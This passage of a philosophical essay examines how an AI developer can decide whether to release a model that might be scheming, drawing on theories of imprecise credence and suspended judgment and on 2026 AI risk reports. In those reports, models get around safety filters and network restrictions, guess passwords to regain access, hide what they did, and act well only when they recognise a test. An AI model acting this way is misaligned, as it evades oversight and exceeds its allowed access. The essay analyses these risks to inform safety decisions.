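He suggests that one option can be better than another to a degree. As a simple illustration, he takes the range of an action's expected value compared with doing nothing and divides its midpoint by half its width. The result runs from −1, if the action is worse on every function, to 1, if it is better on every one. For a pause with equal benefits and harms, the range from −0.1 to 0.3 has a midpoint of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.2, so pausing is better to degree 0.5. The extra 6,000 signatures raise this to about 0.62. Slight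 evidence now makes a slight difference, and a fifth piece of evidence no longer suddenly settles everything.

This seems to me a more sensible way to describe someone whose credence runs from 0.45 to 0.65. But the midpoint has already caused trouble for other rules, and Clifton points out that adding the same consequences to both options can also reverse their order. In Vinding's example, option A has expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1 on four probability functions, and option B has 0, 0, 0 and −2. A has the higher midpoint, 0 compared with −1. Adding −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options changes A's values to 0, −2, 0 and 0, and B's to −1, −1, 1 and −1, so B then has the higher midpoint. Vinding replies that this may be acceptable, since the added consequences affect the total range of each option differently. I find the reversal hard to accept if the added consequences are, say, events in a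 distant galaxy that will happen whatever we do.

DiGiovanni worries that the ends of the range may be too vague for us to say which way it leans. In his 2025 essay, he asks why the range for a pause should be 0.45 to 0.65 instead of 0.42 to 0.66 or 0.5 to 0.7. On Vinding's measure, the first alternative makes a pause better to degree 0.33 and the second to degree 1. The vagueness is at least as much of a problem for maximality, which permits both options if the range is 0.42 to 0.66. If the range is 0.5 to 0.7, a pause is never worse in expectation and is better on every function except the lowest.

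### Adding a third option

Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument about choices among more than two options. Suppose you are clueless about some claim, with a credence that ranges from below 0.01 to above 0.99. You can take a gamble that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, take a gamble that saves 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither gamble is better than the certain option on every credence function in your set, so maximality permits you to save just one life. But if you toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles, you will save 50 lives in expectation on every function.

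This is the same as the argument for E-admissibility, except that the coin replaces the lottery that beat the lighter safeguard. Thornley adds that you may choose any option that is uniquely best on at least one function in your set. A clueless person could therefore pick one function from their set and maximise expected value with it, which he says takes us "almost back to where we began".

Clifton replies that you would have no reason to follow the coin, because once it lands, you face the same gamble you were undecided about before the toss. Another reader accepts much of the argument but thinks "almost" is too strong, because someone who follows Thornley's rule may pick a different function for the next decision.

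The argument rules out very few options for a government deciding whether to pause AI development. Pausing is best on some probability functions in DiGiovanni's range and not pausing is best on others, so the government may still do either. The argument can rule out a half-measure, such as a weak pause with less than half the benefit of a full pause and half its danger, because tossing a coin between a full pause and no pause would be better on every function.

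### Does paralysis refute the view?

Some philosophers, including Richard Yetter Chappell, think that any theory that doesn't imply that we should prefer providing malaria nets to granting wishes must be wrong, however plausible its premises look. We are less confident in any principle about credal sets than we are that saving children's lives is better.

DiGiovanni replies that we can't directly perceive which action has the better total consequences, so our confidence about the nets must come from beliefs about those consequences and can't be stronger than our reasons for those beliefs. I think this is right about effects over millions of years. But the objection still has force against anyone who says we have *no* impartial reason to prefer the nets. The children's lives are part of the total, and it seems wrong that adding uncertainty about other effects should make them stop counting.

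The objection is much weaker when applied to a pause. Well-informed people disagree about whether a pause would reduce existential risk, so a theory that permits either choice doesn't contradict anything obvious. It also doesn't prevent anyone from acting, since they may choose either option.

One reader of DiGiovanni's summary argued that cluelessness should not change what you do. If we are clueless, no other action is better than the one you already favoured, and if we aren't, you were right to favour it. The person in DiGiovanni's example would, if forced to guess, say that a pause would decrease existential risk, so on this argument they should support a pause.

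But this works only if total consequences are all that matter. DiGiovanni thinks duties, such as honesty, can still guide us when we are clueless about the consequences, because they don't depend on how the whole future will go. The same reader objected that telling the truth might, for all we know, cause more dishonesty elsewhere. That would matter to someone who wanted to minimise the total number of lies, but most people who value honesty think they themselves shouldn't lie. In the same way, a legislator might vote for a pause because she thinks nobody should expose the public to such a risk without its consent. Another might vote against it because he thinks the state needs a positive reason to stop people from doing lawful work.

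## Suspending judgment when a decision is due

A legislator who can't tell whether a pause would reduce existential risk can vote on principle, or abstain and wait for another vote. A company with a finished model and a deadline is less able to wait. Suppose the developer from the release decision has promised a group of hospitals an answer by Friday. The company's director has read the test results, thought about how her engineers trained the model, and suspended judgment on whether the model schemes. She can release it fully, release it with safeguards, or withhold it. If she doesn't answer, the hospitals will sign with another supplier, just as they would if she withheld the model.

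Philosophers disagree about what suspending judgment involves, and how the director should spend the days before Friday depends partly on which of them is right.

### Keeping the question open

Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, considers lack of evidence, the reason most people would give for suspending judgment, an incomplete explanation. Poor evidence is a reason not to believe either that the model schemes or that it doesn't. But the director could avoid both beliefs without suspending judgment, by having no attitude to the question at all.

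Friedman's own answer is that we suspend judgment in order to inquire. She argues that you are suspending judgment on a question exactly when you are inquiring into it, in the sense that you want an answer and are alert to information that might supply one. This needn't involve doing anything. A detective who has followed every lead on how a thief escaped from a building, and no longer expects to find out, can still suspend judgment because she remains curious. Similarly, the director can suspend judgment after running every test she knows of, as long as she still wants an answer.

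But if she has lost all interest and wouldn't open an email from a researcher who had noticed something odd about the model, on Friedman's view she has probably stopped suspending judgment, whatever the company's public statement says.

Friedman also says that an open question doesn't lead directly to any particular action. What you do depends on how much you want the answer and what else you want. So the director's attitude gives her a reason to keep looking for evidence of scheming, but she could do that whether she releases the model or withholds it.

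### Putting off a judgment

In *Being Neutral*, McGrath thinks that philosophers have confused several different states. He uses "suspending judgment" for putting off a belief until later, or until some condition holds. He distinguishes this from the kind of inquiring attitude Friedman describes and from agnosticism, which he defines as a level of confidence too low for belief and too high for disbelief.

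These states can call for different reasons. In an example he takes from Mark Schroeder, you have spots on your skin that are probably harmless, and a conclusive test result will arrive in a few days. The coming result is a good reason to wait before making up your mind, but it isn't a reason to be only moderately confident today, since your confidence should depend on the evidence you already have.

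In another example, you are reading the only document that bears on whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture, and an official is about to destroy it. You will never be better placed to judge, so you have a reason not to put off judging. But if the document makes it about 50% likely that the leader gave the order, you should still be agnostic.

Suppose an outside laboratory will send the director a decisive report on Monday. She then has a reason to put off judging until Monday, but her decision is due the Friday before, whether or not she has judged. If the report were coming on Thursday, she could wait for it before judging or deciding.

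McGrath adds that people can be at fault for suspending judgment. He imagines a politician who suspends judgment about climate change to avoid feeling pressure to act against his donors' wishes. The same criticism would apply to a director who keeps asking for one more study because a verdict might oblige her to withhold a profitable model.

### Evidence nobody has finished reading

The director may also be undecided because she hasn't finished thinking. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel distinguishes transitional attitudes, which we hold while we are still working out what our evidence supports, from terminal attitudes, which we reach at the end. Credences and suspended judgments can each be transitional or terminal.

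Staffel's example is Una, a logic student who has to say whether a formula is a tautology (true whatever its parts stand for). Una starts at 50%, writes out a truth table and becomes 80% confident. She begins a proof to check her answer, but runs out of time and writes "tautology". Staffel thinks we are usually reluctant to act on transitional attitudes, and do so only when something such as a deadline forces us to.

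Suppose testing produced 4,000 pages of the model's written reasoning, and the director's staff have read half. The unread pages may already contain strong evidence about scheming. Staffel's *Suspension in Inquiry* uses a similar case to argue that McGrath's distinctions aren't enough. Detective Fletcher expects a DNA result tomorrow and stops work for the night. The evidence she already has points to the gardener. She could work this out in a couple of hours, but she hasn't yet. It seems reasonable for her to be agnostic tonight, but on standard theories of justification, her confidence should match her total evidence, which incriminates the gardener. Staffel concludes that transitional attitudes need their own standard of justification.

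That standard doesn't excuse everything. Staffel contrasts Fletcher with Detective Tupper, who jumps to a conclusion without appreciating that evidence he already has undermines it. A director who declared the model clean based on the first 2,000 pages would be more like Tupper.

The director should have her staff read the rest before Friday if they can. If they can't, she will have to act on a provisional view, as Una did, and she should tell the hospitals that it is provisional. But Una only had to write down the more likely answer, while the director also has to weigh the consequences. An 80% credence that the model is honest doesn't make full release the best option, because on the values given earlier a schemer would do ten times as much harm as an honest model would do good.

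### A range that starts at zero

Bas van Fraassen, who devised the cube factory example, tried to fit agnosticism into probability theory. According to *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?* (Duncan 2003), he represented every agnostic by a range of probabilities that starts at 0 and can end at any number above 0.

Conditionalisation never raises a probability of 0, as the philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out. Suppose the director's range for scheming is 0 to 0.5, and she finds evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the model schemes than if it doesn't. The upper end rises to 0.999, but the lower end stays at 0. Excluding 0 from the range doesn't help, because belief inertia still keeps the lower end at 0.

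Duncan thinks this makes the agnostic a dogmatist. Duncan doesn't believe in God, but he can imagine changing his mind if a voice boomed from above and a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, then appeared in the sky. Someone whose range started at 0 could see all this and still count as agnostic. Similarly, a director whose range started at 0 could catch her model copying itself to an outside server, along with a written plan to seize power, and still count as agnostic about scheming.

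The proposal also classifies the wrong people as agnostics. A director whose credence in scheming ranges from 0 to 0.001 is nearly sure that the model is honest, but van Fraassen's definition makes her an agnostic. The definition excludes a director with a range from 0.1 to 0.9, who seems much more undecided.

Hájek disputed the proposal in *Agnosticism meets bayesianism* (1998), and Friedman lists him among philosophers who instead treat suspension as a middling credence. Bradley Monton also judged van Fraassen's account inadequate, in the same journal that year. McKaughan and Drake (2012), in *Representing Vague Opinion*, object more generally that people's judgments are usually not uniform across the outcomes they consider. For example, the director may take 0.1 more seriously than 0.001 without ruling out either.

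Van Fraassen also came to have doubts about ranges. In *Vague Expectation Value Loss* (2006), he argued that updating a set of probability functions on apparently irrelevant news can destroy previously explicit expectations, much as reading White's painted coin destroys a precise credence in heads. He concluded that stable opinions of this kind seem to need a more complex model.

### Three directors who all suspend judgment

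Suppose three directors with the same options have credences of 0.03, 0.15 and 0.4 that their models scheme. None of them regards the question as settled, and each is still looking for evidence. On Friedman's account, all three suspend judgment. According to Staffel, Friedman argues that any degree of belief in a claim is, in principle, compatible with suspending judgment on it. McGrath might say that the first director's credence is too low for her to be agnostic, but she could still be putting off judgment.

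If they maximise expected value using the figures from the release decision, the first should release her model fully, the second should use safeguards and the third should withhold hers. So you can't tell what a director should do just from knowing that she suspends judgment.

Someone can also suspend judgment without having any credence. McGrath describes a juror who, told by the judge to wait for all the evidence, puts the question of the defendant's guilt out of her mind until the end of the trial. He also describes a first-year student who opens a neuroscience textbook to a question about neurotransmitters and depression and would feel silly having any level of confidence in an answer. Both might accept certain bets if asked. McGrath suggests that this would show what attitudes they were disposed to form, which they may not have had before being asked. Likewise, a director's signature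 on Friday might not show that she had a credence on Thursday.

You can have an imprecise credence without suspending judgment. If your range for the claim that a pocket calculator is scheming runs from 0 to one in a billion, your credence is imprecise, but you have presumably concluded that it isn't scheming. A critic who answers the counting argument with "a range, or no judgment" is therefore offering two different views. The range restricts which probabilities you may use, while suspended judgment is an attitude toward a question and may leave your probabilities unchanged.

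Friedman's more ambitious argument for distinguishing suspension from credence is that suspension can be permissible even when your credence has to be 0. For example, there might be an endless list of exact goals that a model could have. If you give them all the same credence, it must be 0, since any positive number would eventually add up to more than 1. Yet if you have no evidence about which goal the model has, you can apparently suspend judgment on whether it has the first one.

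Del Rio replies in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) that this argument relies on two different notions of rationality and two different kinds of missing evidence. Once we separate them, he thinks, the argument either is invalid or has implausible premises. A critic of counting should also be wary of the example, because the credence of 0 comes from treating all the goals alike. Del Rio still largely agrees with Friedman's conclusion, since he argues elsewhere that every attempt to identify suspension with a credence or a set of credences faces serious problems.

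### The objection that sceptics can't act

The ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics suspended judgment about nearly everything, and their opponents said that nobody could live that way. The Stoics held that to act, you must first assent to something, such as that this is bread and that you should eat it, so someone who never assented would never act. Plutarch records opponents making the same complaint by asking why a person who suspends judgment walks to the door rather than into the wall when he wants to go out.

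In *Outlines of Scepticism*, the main surviving account of the school, Sextus Empiricus replies that sceptics follow appearances. They accept that honey appears sweet but suspend judgment on whether it is sweet by nature. He lists four guides that let them act without holding opinions: their natural capacity to perceive and think, hunger and thirst, the laws and customs of their community, and the skills they have been taught.

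This is a good answer to the charge that sceptics can't act at all. The director can sign a release form, or refuse to, without deciding whether the model schemes. It is less clear that Sextus's guides would help her choose.

Following appearances seems to mean releasing the model, since it appears honest, even though a schemer would appear honest too. The director cares about what the model will do once it has a chance of getting power, whereas someone eating honey at breakfast cares only about how the honey appears.

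Sextus does allow sceptics to go beyond what they see at the moment. If you have often observed smoke together with fire, smoke may remind you of fire, and you can act on that. He rejects signs that supposedly reveal something nobody has observed, as when philosophers infer the soul from the body's movements. The director's evidence is closer to the second kind. Nobody has a collection of confirmed schemers from ordinary training, so nobody has learned from experience which test results go with scheming.

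The remaining guides are custom and skill. Suppose the company has always released a model once it passed a standard list of tests. That custom developed with models that may not have understood their situation well enough to scheme, so following it now assumes that the new model is relevantly similar to the old ones. Other industries' customs conflict. Software companies often release a product and repair it later, while drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. The director can't follow both customs, and no further custom determines which applies to a model that might be a schemer.

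Critics asked what a sceptic would do if a tyrant threatened to torture him unless he committed some unspeakable act. Sextus answered that the sceptic would probably choose according to the laws and customs he grew up with. This works as a prediction. A director from a software company might well release the model, while one from a drug company might withhold it, but neither would have a reason to think her own training was the better guide.

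### More testing before Friday

If suspending judgment means continuing to inquire, the director should at least use the week she has. She should favour work that her staff can finish by Thursday and that could change her choice. Reading the remaining 2,000 pages may be more useful than ordering a test that will take a month.

Sometimes she can tell whether to wait without any view on how likely scheming is. Suppose the hospitals would accept a month's delay, which would lower the value of the outcome by 1, and a perfect test for scheming would be ready by then. If the model turned out to be honest, she would release it fully and get 9, compared with 6 for releasing it now with safeguards. If it turned out to be a schemer, she would withhold it and lose 1, compared with losing 20 with safeguards. So waiting is better than releasing it now with safeguards in both cases. But full release now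 is better than waiting if the model is honest, because she would get 10, and withholding it for good is better than waiting if it is a schemer, because she would lose nothing.

The test can be imperfect. If the director would release the model fully after a pass, waiting still beats safeguards whether or not the model is a schemer, as long as fewer than 19% of schemers pass. If half of them pass, waiting loses 51 on average when the model is a schemer, and the better option again depends on how probable that is. So the director needs a view on how often schemers pass the test, but may not need one on how likely the model is to be a schemer.

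If the hospitals won't wait, she has to decide on Friday with the question still open. Because she still wants the answer, she has some reason to prefer a choice that lets her act on what she learns later. She can shut down a monitored service running on her own computers, but she can't take back the model's weights once she publishes them. If she withholds the model, she can keep testing it, though she won't see how it behaves in hospitals. How much benefit to patients she should give up to keep her options open depends on how much she values the answer and fears the harm.

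### What the director may not assume

Suppose an engineer argues that the model isn't a schemer, so the company can save money by dropping the monitoring. A director who suspends judgment can't accept this argument, because she hasn't accepted its premise.

In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley defended a general principle of this kind: you should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if you know it. In one of their examples, someone offers you a cent for your ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery. You reason that your ticket will lose, that a losing ticket is worth nothing, and that you should therefore take the cent. This is bad reasoning, even though your ticket almost certainly will lose. Their explanation is that you don't know it will.

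The principle also rules out the opposite argument, that the model is a schemer and the director must therefore withhold it. She may reason from what she does know, such as that the model passed certain tests or that it might be a schemer. Hawthorne and Stanley also let people reason from known chances, so you may refuse the cent because you know that your ticket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. But the director knows of no comparable chance that her model is a schemer.

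This rules out several arguments she might hear before Friday, but it doesn't rule out full release, safeguards or withholding. She could reject a second set of safeguards worth 5 if the model is honest and −25 if it schemes, because the original set is better in both cases. None of the three options is worse than another in both cases, so she needs a way to weigh each option's gain if the model is honest against its loss if the model schemes.

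You also don't have to suspend judgment to justify caution. You may believe that nobody will steal your car this year and still buy insurance, because theft has some small probability. Likewise, a director who believed that her model was honest could have good reason to keep monitoring it.

Flamini's (2024) account of suspension fits such a director. He argues that suspending judgment is a mental act that doesn't require a neutral state of belief, and he connects it with acceptance. As Staffel explains, accepting a claim means treating it as true for some purpose, for example by using it as a premise, and you can do this voluntarily and without believing it. You can accept Newton's physics for a calculation while knowing it is wrong. If suspending judgment is suspending acceptance, the director could believe the model is honest and still decline to use that as a premise when she signs the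 form.

When designing safeguards, she might also accept the premise that the model *is* a schemer. Security engineers often work this way, and they needn't think an attack is likely. But if she accepted the same premise when deciding whether to release the model, she would always withhold it. The evidence doesn't settle which premise to accept for which task, so she has to consider which mistake would be worse.

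### Promises, defaults and other reasons

The director may have reasons to act that don't depend on how likely scheming is. Suppose the law forbids selling a medical system without an independent audit, and nobody has audited this one. She then has to withhold it, even if she has no opinion on scheming. Or suppose she has promised to tell the hospitals about any serious doubt. She can keep that promise on Friday whichever option she chooses.

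Institutions that often have to act without an answer tend to adopt a default. In criminal trials, for example, jurors who have a reasonable doubt about the defendant's guilt must vote to acquit. If the company's rule were to release a model only once someone had shown that it wasn't a schemer, a director who suspended judgment would withhold it. If the rule were to release a model unless someone had shown that it was a schemer, she would release it. Under either rule, she could suspend judgment and still make a decision by Friday.

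The company still has to choose the rule, and its choice depends on which error it thinks is worse. Criminal courts favour acquittal in doubtful cases because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. The company must also decide how much evidence it needs to show that a model isn't a schemer. It would never release anything if it demanded certainty, so it has to decide how much risk to tolerate. That works much like setting a probability threshold, even if nobody writes down a number.

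Other duties can depend on probability too. Suppose the director has promised the hospitals a full release. She should probably keep her word if she thinks the chance that the model is a schemer is one in a million, but she should break it and apologise if she thinks the chance is one in two. Bracketing, which sets aside effects we can't weigh, would let her ignore the danger and keep the promise, but that seems reckless when the danger is what made her hesitate.

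So unless a law or a firm default settles the decision, the director will probably need some view of how likely scheming is, or a decision rule that works with a very wide range of probabilities. She can have either and still suspend judgment. With a credence of 0.15, she could release the model with safeguards on Friday, tell the hospitals that she doesn't know whether it schemes, and have her staff keep reading the transcripts the following week.

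## How AI developers justified release decisions in 2026

Real developers face the same problem as the director, but their test reports are much longer and there are no agreed values for the outcomes. In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic released two of its Claude models with written ratings of the risk.

### What "very low" covers

In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rates overall alignment risk as very low, though higher than for the models the company released before Claude Mythos Preview.

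The rating covers significantly harmful outcomes that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would substantially enable, rather than scheming itself. The company has in mind a model that people rely on heavily and that has wide access to sensitive assets, can act on its own, and can hide what it does. Such a model might irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

A schemer could do this, but so could a model with some other fault, and a schemer with few opportunities might do little damage. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being a schemer, and a schemer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk from scheming is then 1 in 5,000, the same as if the two figures were 0.1% and 20%. A reader who learns only that the risk is very low can't tell these cases apart, and Anthropic's section on alignment risk contains no probability of scheming.

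Much of the evidence comes from monitoring Opus 5 at work inside Anthropic. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. In one case, an unfinished version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to complete its task and had no goal of its own. Automated monitoring found no deliberate underperformance in tests and no long-running strategic deception.

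The 0.01% figure is reassuring about everyday misbehaviour but has little bearing on scheming, because a schemer waiting for a chance at power would behave well in nearly all its responses.

Anthropic also tested how well Opus 5 could hide a harmful task from a monitor. It did better than some recent models and worse than Mythos Preview. Opus 5 often recognised that it was being tested, though less often than some other recent models. To make this less likely, Anthropic ran some tests on its real code, starting from real work sessions that gave the model good opportunities to undermine the company. Anthropic concluded that test recognition was unlikely to have significantly weakened its overall findings.

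Anthropic based the rating largely on a comparison with earlier models. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, and seemed no worse aligned, so Anthropic saw no reason to raise the risk above the level set for Mythos Preview in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026). Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases had caught earlier versions of it actively hiding what they did, but did not think that this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. If that judgment was wrong, the rating for Opus 5 is probably wrong too, since the comparison provides no independent check on it.

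### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, keeps the "low" rating, which in that card covers catastrophic harm from misalignment. The card's summary gives no number for "low".

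Opus 5.5 has a worse rating than Opus 5, even though it behaved better in tests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios.

This makes sense if the incidents changed how much a good test result should count. Anthropic says the earliest incident happened in April and that it didn't notice for about three months. In another, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A schemer, by contrast, would tend to behave well in anything it took for a test, so this incident is weak evidence of scheming. But the delay in noticing the earliest incident is good evidence that Anthropic can overlook serious misbehaviour, and a schemer's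 chance of passing unnoticed may be higher than the company had thought.

Suppose you started with a credence of 0.25 that a model schemes, and it passed a test that non-schemers always pass and schemers pass 10% of the time. Your credence would fall to about 0.03. If the incidents persuade you that schemers might pass anywhere from 10% to 30% of the time, your credence becomes a range from about 0.03 to 0.09, which is a natural way to understand "increased uncertainty". But someone who keeps exact credences could settle on a pass rate of 20% and arrive at about 0.06, so Anthropic could use the phrase without adopting ranges.

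It is also hard to know how much Anthropic's estimate of the risk changed when it moved from "very low" to "low". Two months earlier, in June, Anthropic (2026) had corrected an editing mistake in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose summary gave the risk as "low" while the detailed section gave it as "very low".

### Eight claims and no numbers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains the full argument for the new rating. The argument has eight main claims, most of them graded in words such as "unlikely" and "low". The claim closest to scheming is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term means dangerous misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed and that affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations. The company supports the claim in four ways.

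| Source of evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to produce misaligned models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of these models' alignment | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

Four moderately reassuring pieces of evidence can together be very reassuring, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose each piece alone would lower someone's credence from 50% to either 10% ("unlikely") or 30% ("somewhat unlikely"). If the pieces are independent, all four together lower it to about 0.2%.

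But if one schemer in ten could hide from every check the company makes, as in the earlier testing example, all four together can't bring the probability below about 9%. Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine its oversight, and much of the rest of the argument depends on this. Among the report's limitations, it lists that it may have underestimated these capabilities and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

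The starting point of 0.5 also matters. It came from treating "misaligned" and "not misaligned" as equally likely, which Anthropic doesn't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) and its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 both begin the case for safety with a claim headed "Prior expectations". The company bases these expectations on its experience with earlier models, on what training rewards, and on how hard researchers have found it to deliberately produce coherently or subtly misaligned models.

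This is the kind of evidence Carlsmith asked his critics for, because it concerns the effects of training and doesn't depend on counting goals. It has the same weaknesses as the record of 50 clean models discussed earlier, because the previous models were less capable and, although Anthropic found no severe misalignment in them, it may have missed some.

### Withholding a model after a failed test

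Both of Anthropic's models did well enough for the company to release them. Suppose another developer's model fails its internal tests because it sometimes does things nobody has given it permission to do, and the developer shelves the planned release.

The developer doesn't need a probability of scheming to justify withholding a model that exceeds its authority. The model might do so because it is too eager to finish a task, misunderstands its instructions, or wants power. Using the values in the earlier release example, suppose this fault would do 40 units of damage after a full release even if the model were honest, and that safeguards would prevent four-fifths of the damage. For an honest model, full release is then worth −30 and release with safeguards −2. Both are worse for a schemer. Withholding the model is therefore best at every probability of scheming, and all the decision rules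 discussed earlier require it.

The probability of scheming matters once the developer tries to fix the fault. As with OpenAI's training against covert actions, a better result afterwards could mean that the model has improved or only that it behaves well when it recognises a test. A developer can therefore justify withholding a model that tests badly without any view about scheming, but a good result may not be enough to justify release.

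### Which decision rule fits?

These comparisons are an interpretation, since the reasons Anthropic gave for its ratings don't include any of the rules discussed earlier.

Anthropic's releases are compatible with the worst-case rule if the company's upper probability of scheming is below about 0.23, given the values in the release example. But they are equally compatible with maximising expected value using an exact credence of 0.1.

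A limit on the upper probability of catastrophe is perhaps the closest match to the language of the ratings. Under this rule, the company judges that the risk is at most "low", finds this acceptable and releases the model. However, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in July and "low" in September, and released a model both times, so any limit it has must be high enough to permit a "low" risk. A limit restrains a company only if it is fixed in advance, because otherwise the company can keep raising it as the rating rises.

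A developer that shelves a model after a failed test is postponing an action, and it could do so while firmly believing that the model isn't a schemer. Shelving therefore doesn't require suspended judgment, although it looks more like it. Anthropic, by contrast, could have released Opus 5.5 while suspending judgment about whether it schemes. As the example of the three directors showed, a person can suspend judgment on a question, have a low credence and act on that credence.

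Anthropic's situation also differs from the release example, where withholding a model had a value of 0 whether or not the model was a schemer. Axios reported that Anthropic had an internal model it called Model 2, apparently more powerful than Mythos, and didn't plan to release it. But a model withheld from the public could still do harm if staff continue to use it. Several of the dangers Anthropic describes arise inside the company, where a model could interfere with safety research, hide flaws in code or corrupt the training data for later models. The worst-case rule therefore wouldn't necessarily favour withholding a model over releasing it carefully.

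### Could a safety case succeed without a prior?

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run, one that produces a model at the limit of current capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Anthropic's August report has a similar form but covers models that already existed.

Some safety cases don't need a prior on scheming because they assume the model is a schemer. If a developer can show that the model would still have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from scheming can't be higher than 1 in 10,000. The developer might argue that the model is too weak to do such harm, or that safeguards would almost certainly stop it.

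This gets harder as models become more capable. In its August report, Anthropic claims only that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose that means 60%, and that a model misaligned in this way would cause a catastrophe without mitigation. To keep the risk below 1 in 1,000, the probability of such misalignment would have to be below 0.25%. The argument about safeguards isn't enough, so the developer has to show that the misalignment is improbable.

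The probability of scheming after testing depends on the probability assigned before testing. Suppose that a regulator will accept a model only if the upper probability of scheming is at most 1% after testing, and that non-schemers always pass. The table gives the largest share of schemers that could pass the tests without pushing the upper probability above 1%.

| Upper probability before testing | Largest acceptable pass rate for schemers |
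|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 3% |
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% |

A developer could try to measure the pass rate by deliberately training models to scheme and checking how many its tests catch. With a starting probability of 0.25, it would have to catch all of about 100 models to be 95% confident that the pass rate was below 3%. With a starting probability of 0.90, it would have to catch all of about 2,700. The models would also have to be independent of each other and resemble schemers that arise by accident, which nobody can currently confirm.

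If the regulator starts with a vacuous credence, no imperfect test can bring the upper probability of scheming below 1. Such a regulator could still approve a model that was too weak to cause a catastrophe, but it would have to reject every safety case that relied on test results to rule out scheming. For a safety case of that kind to succeed, the developer and the regulator must therefore agree on the highest reasonable prior probability of scheming, though not on a single number or a lower limit.

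OpenAI's proposal adds a difficulty because the finished model doesn't exist during the training run. The developer can test unfinished versions, but good behaviour in a less capable version is weak evidence of how the finished model will behave. The developer could ask for permission to continue only until the next check, arguing that the model will still be too weak to do serious harm by then. That argument fails if abilities appear suddenly, and Anthropic's own report lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

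### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to basing policy on starting probabilities like these. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is about the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, but much of it also applies to scheming.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of many similar drivers, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth from well-tested physics, but we have no such theory of AI. The third way is to rely on forecasters' judgment, but they doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at estimating the probability of very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives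 a probability of 1% to events that have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. She is wrong by a factor of 100, but this worsens her Brier score by only about 0.0001 on average, so a tournament would hardly reveal the mistake.

They also think a government needs to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that it can't do this with a number whose basis nobody can examine. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

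One objection is that a government that refuses to put a number on the risk still has to give it some weight. If it requires a policy to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, it gives the risk almost no weight. In the release example, safeguards reduced an honest model's value from 10 to 6. Someone who required them to be worthwhile without any risk of scheming would reject them, as would someone with a credence of 0, but the first person's assumption is harder to criticise because it is unstated.

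Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that good safeguards also protect against hackers, careless users and models that exceed their authority. If these problems would do more than 5 in damage after the full release of an honest model, and safeguards would prevent four-fifths of it, the safeguards are worthwhile even if the probability of scheming is zero. That is quite plausible after the incidents of 2026. But this argument doesn't justify a precaution that is useful only against schemers, such as an expensive search for hidden goals. A government considering one would still have to decide how seriously to take scheming.

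The reply also doesn't make anyone's number more reliable, because a decision can give scheming a certain weight without that weight being justified. It does give developers a reason to publish the weights they use, since others can then question them. For example, a company could announce in advance that it will release a model only if it can rule out a probability of scheming above 5%. It wouldn't have to claim to know the probability, but outsiders could ask what evidence ruled out a higher one.
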